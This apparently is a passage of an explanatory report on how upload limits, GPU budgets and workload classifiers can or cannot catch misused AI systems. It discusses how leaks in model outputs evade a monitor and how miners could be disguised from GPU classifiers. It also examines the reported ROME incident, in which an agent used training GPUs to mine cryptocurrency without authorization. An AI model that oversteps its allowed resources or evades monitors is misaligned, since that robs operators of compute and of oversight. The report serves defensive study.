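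The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who knew the seed and altered fewer tokens did better. On one model, the monitor never detected a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, a thief who controlled all of the billion daily answers, at about 500 tokens each, could remove 1.9 GB per day and would need almost a year and a half to copy 1 TB. A real theft would give the monitor many more answers to examine, but this might not help, because the model's normal mismatches looked too much like those the thief caused.

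The check also can't stop a model from leaking information in answers it wrote itself, because a trusted copy given the same question and seed would write the same text, and the answer would pass. To guard against a misbehaving model, the operator still needs the cap on total data and some way to judge the text's content.

### Small secrets and short messages

An upload limit does little to protect smaller secrets. At 10 GB per day, a server can send out a 256-bit encryption key in less than a thousandth of a second. Such a key can be as valuable as the weights, since a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the model needs only the key to decrypt it.

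The methods developers use to build their models are also small enough to send out within an upload limit. A later RAND report notes that they can leak through conversations or from a screen that someone else can see. These methods could help a rival train a similar model without stealing any weights.

Attackers who control the data centre may not need to copy the weights, because, as Redwood Research points out, they could use the model where it is, without the usual monitoring. Redwood considers this less bad than losing the weights but still a potentially huge problem. An upload limit that allows ordinary answers would also allow, for example, instructions for a break-in at another company, which would fit in two or three of them.

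## ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency on GPUs provisioned for training

Limits on uploads and GPU use cap the number of bytes, chips and hours, but they don't restrict what an agent uploads or computes. In late 2025, a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent had mined cryptocurrency on some of the team's GPUs, performing huge numbers of calculations in the hope of earning newly issued coins. The team had already provisioned those GPUs for its own work, so the agent could have mined on them without exceeding any limit on quantity.

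### What the developers observed

The team described the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report that introduces ROME, an open-source language model for programming and other multi-step tasks. ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion active at any time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. It solved 57.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software.

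Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt ran in its own sandbox, and the sandbox software had resource controls and a separate network policy for each sandbox.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of unauthorized network activity from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a break-in or a misconfigured network. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

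The team says the first sign came from the firewall, not from its training curves, the graphs that track a run's progress. Resource records later helped the team look for the cause.

According to *Let It Flow*, the task prompts contained no instruction to mine cryptocurrency, and the tasks did not require it. The mining diverted computing power from training and raised costs, but the paper doesn't state how many GPUs the agent used or for how long.

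In response, the team collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built a system that plants traps in ordinary tasks. A trap can be in the prompt, the files the agent is working on or a tool's description. In one example, a code-editing task nudges the agent towards changing protected system files. The team then produced example solutions that avoid the traps, for use in later training. Training on these solutions may make an agent less likely to misuse a GPU, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do if the training fails.

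### Motives that the developers did not report

Several press accounts attributed a motive to the agent. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* said that the agent had "figured out" that more computing power would improve its performance, so it took extra GPUs. The developers did not report that the agent reasoned this way or that it took extra GPUs. Mining also uses computing power, so it would not have given the agent more for its tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described a "side hustle", which suggests that the agent wanted an income.

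A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *the first confirmed instance of an llm going rogue*, credited the discovery to resource metrics. It also said the agent had decided money would help it complete its task, but commenters objected that the developers had given no such motive.

The developers describe the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of the agent's tool use during reinforcement learning. In AI safety, an instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to the theory that powerful AI systems will share certain instrumental goals whatever their overall mission. But a side effect happens without being intended, so the developers' phrase doesn't establish that the agent was trying to acquire anything.

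It is also uncertain whether the agent chose to mine. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the developers ruled out planted instructions and any other manipulation. *Let It Flow* says only that no prompt requested the mining. A commenter on *sfv's shortform* suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package, which then did the mining. The logs, as the developers describe them, would fit that explanation too, since the agent would have started the installation.

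A commenter on the LessWrong post also questions whether ROME was the model that mined the cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* discusses the incident in its section on preparing training data, and other models generated much of that data, so one of them may have been responsible instead. However, the developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning.

Another commenter quotes a later statement on X and attributes it to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model that was supposed to investigate abnormal processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. This reportedly happened in a strictly isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it. That is hard to reconcile with the original account of repeated firewall alerts, diverted GPUs and behaviour outside the intended sandbox. The original account is more detailed, but an outsider can't settle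 the conflict without the logs.

A GPU budget also could not distinguish between real mining, a malicious package and a realistic simulation, because all three could use the same number of GPU-hours.

### What a resource record could have shown

Suppose a training job has 16 GPUs for a day, or 384 GPU-hours, and an agent mines cryptocurrency on two of them for six hours. The mining uses 12 GPU-hours, but the job's total is still at most 384. An auditor who compares the total with the allocation will find that the job stayed within its budget. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 was easier to spot because the amount was abnormal.

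A more detailed record of resource use might reveal mining. Alibaba Cloud tells its customers that signs of mining include processor use that stays or repeatedly rises above 80%, slow applications, and alerts about contact with a mining pool, a group of miners who share their work and rewards. High processor use is a useful warning on a web server that is normally almost idle, but it is much less informative on a training server, because the operator wants to keep the hardware busy.

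Activity at odd times is similarly hard to define. Training continues overnight, and GPU demand in this kind of training swings widely by design. *Let It Flow* explains that demand peaks when the system starts a new batch of attempts, then drops while a few long attempts finish. Updating the weights takes another short burst of work. The software moves GPUs back and forth between running attempts and updating weights to reduce idle time. Agent training also mixes work limited by computing speed, work limited by memory bandwidth, heavy CPU use, and irregular bursts of scoring, as Gao, Zhao and colleagues describe in *ROLLART*. An auditor can't tell whether a busy GPU is suspicious without knowing what it was supposed to be doing at that moment.

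Mining might also slow the training. If a cycle normally takes 10 minutes and its speed depends equally on all 16 GPUs, losing two of them would lengthen it to

10 × 16 ÷ 14 ≈ 11.4 minutes.

A single unusually long attempt could cause the same delay. And if the agent mined only on GPUs that were waiting for the last attempts to finish, the cycle might not get longer.

Power draw is more promising, because two programs can keep a GPU equally busy and still use different amounts of electricity. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compared several workloads on an Nvidia L40S. The GPU reported that its compute units were 100% busy both during training and during RowHammer, an attack that accesses memory repeatedly to corrupt nearby data. But it drew 349 watts for training and 237 for RowHammer. A stand-in for a mining program showed a mismatch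 between the reported use of the compute units and the clock speed, which stayed fixed. Each workload ran alone on the GPU, however, and a miner that shared a GPU with training could be harder to detect.

### Telling kinds of GPU work apart

Researchers have tried to identify automatically what GPUs are being used for, mainly so that regulators could detect secret training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, recorded once per second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs covered training, inference (using a finished model to produce answers) and other work, including 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. A classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

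An operator looking for a miner has the opposite problem from a regulator, because training is the permitted activity. The classifier mistook 3.06% of other work for training, and a miner in that group would escape notice. It also mistook 1.1% of training for other work, which would be a false alarm. With one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 per day, the false alarms would come to

2,880 × 0.011 ≈ 32 per GPU per day.

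The operator could wait for several suspicious results in a row before investigating, but this would help less if the classifier kept making the same mistake about the same program.

For an agent like ROME, a classifier that separates training from everything else would also use the wrong categories, because it would group legitimate work with mining. During reinforcement learning, generating the attempts often takes about 70% of the time, according to research that *Let It Flow* cites, and the GPUs are doing inference while this happens.

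In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) classified GPU work as training, inference or non-AI. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded tiny changes in its current for five seconds at a time. Their classifier first separates AI from non-AI work, which is the distinction an operator would need to detect mining. It was 97% accurate across the three categories on previously unseen AI models. That figure also counts confusion between training and inference as errors, so it doesn't measure the chance of missing a miner.

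Both research teams then tried to defeat their own classifiers by disguising training as something else:

| | Built-in measurements | Power-cable probe |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements per second | 1 | 10 million |
| Hardware tested | 9 GPU models | One H200 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |

For the classifier that used built-in measurements, the hardest disguises to detect came from attackers who could study an earlier version of it. For the one that used the probe, the hardest was a program that updated only a small set of added weights and hid these updates among long stretches of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for a brief dip in power during the updates. Both classifiers did much better after training on examples of the same disguise, so the main danger is a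 disguise that nobody has tried before.

Unfamiliar hardware can also cause failures. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs was often below 50%. Training it on eight GPU models and testing it on the ninth raised accuracy to over 99%. Gargiulo and Kulp have not yet shown that their method works on a second GPU.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that detection has a lasting advantage over disguise. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as just processing it, and the extra energy is hard to hide. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. But neither team tested a miner disguised as training, which would not face the same obstacle. It could add useless calculations to imitate training, or mine more slowly. Earlier researchers cited by Rahman and Tajdari expected slower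 mining to evade detection but reduce profit. An agent that uses somebody else's GPUs pays nothing for them, so it can easily afford to lose some profit.

The measurements also have to be genuine. A company hiding its training from a regulator controls the software that reads the GPU's counters, so it could invent readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp propose the external probe for this reason, but it requires physical access to the GPUs. Alibaba's team wanted to know what its own servers were doing, so the built-in counters would have been good enough as long as the agent could not tamper with the software that read them.

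Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of computation, not whether anyone had authorized it. Mining is part of the job if a security researcher asks an agent to study a mining program. An agent could also use GPUs provisioned for training to train an unauthorized copy of itself, and that work would match both the budget and the expected category.

### Separate budgets for separate programs

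By dividing the budget more finely, an operator can sometimes check how much compute is used instead of what it is used for. In the example, the operator could assign all 16 GPUs to the software that trains and runs the model, and none to the sandboxes where the agent's tools run. The agent would then have no GPU to mine with from a sandbox, and an auditor could confirm that the sandboxes had no GPUs without having to recognize mining.

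The separation also has to cover anything the sandboxes share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's July 2026 evaluations, in which agents in separate sandboxes were still connected through a shared internal service.

A GPU budget of zero works for tasks such as fixing a website, where the agent's programs don't need a GPU, but not for training a small image classifier. For that task, the operator could allow one GPU for two hours. This would cap the loss at two GPU-hours, but the agent could still use them for mining. To detect this, the operator would have to check which programs ran and whether they produced the classifier.
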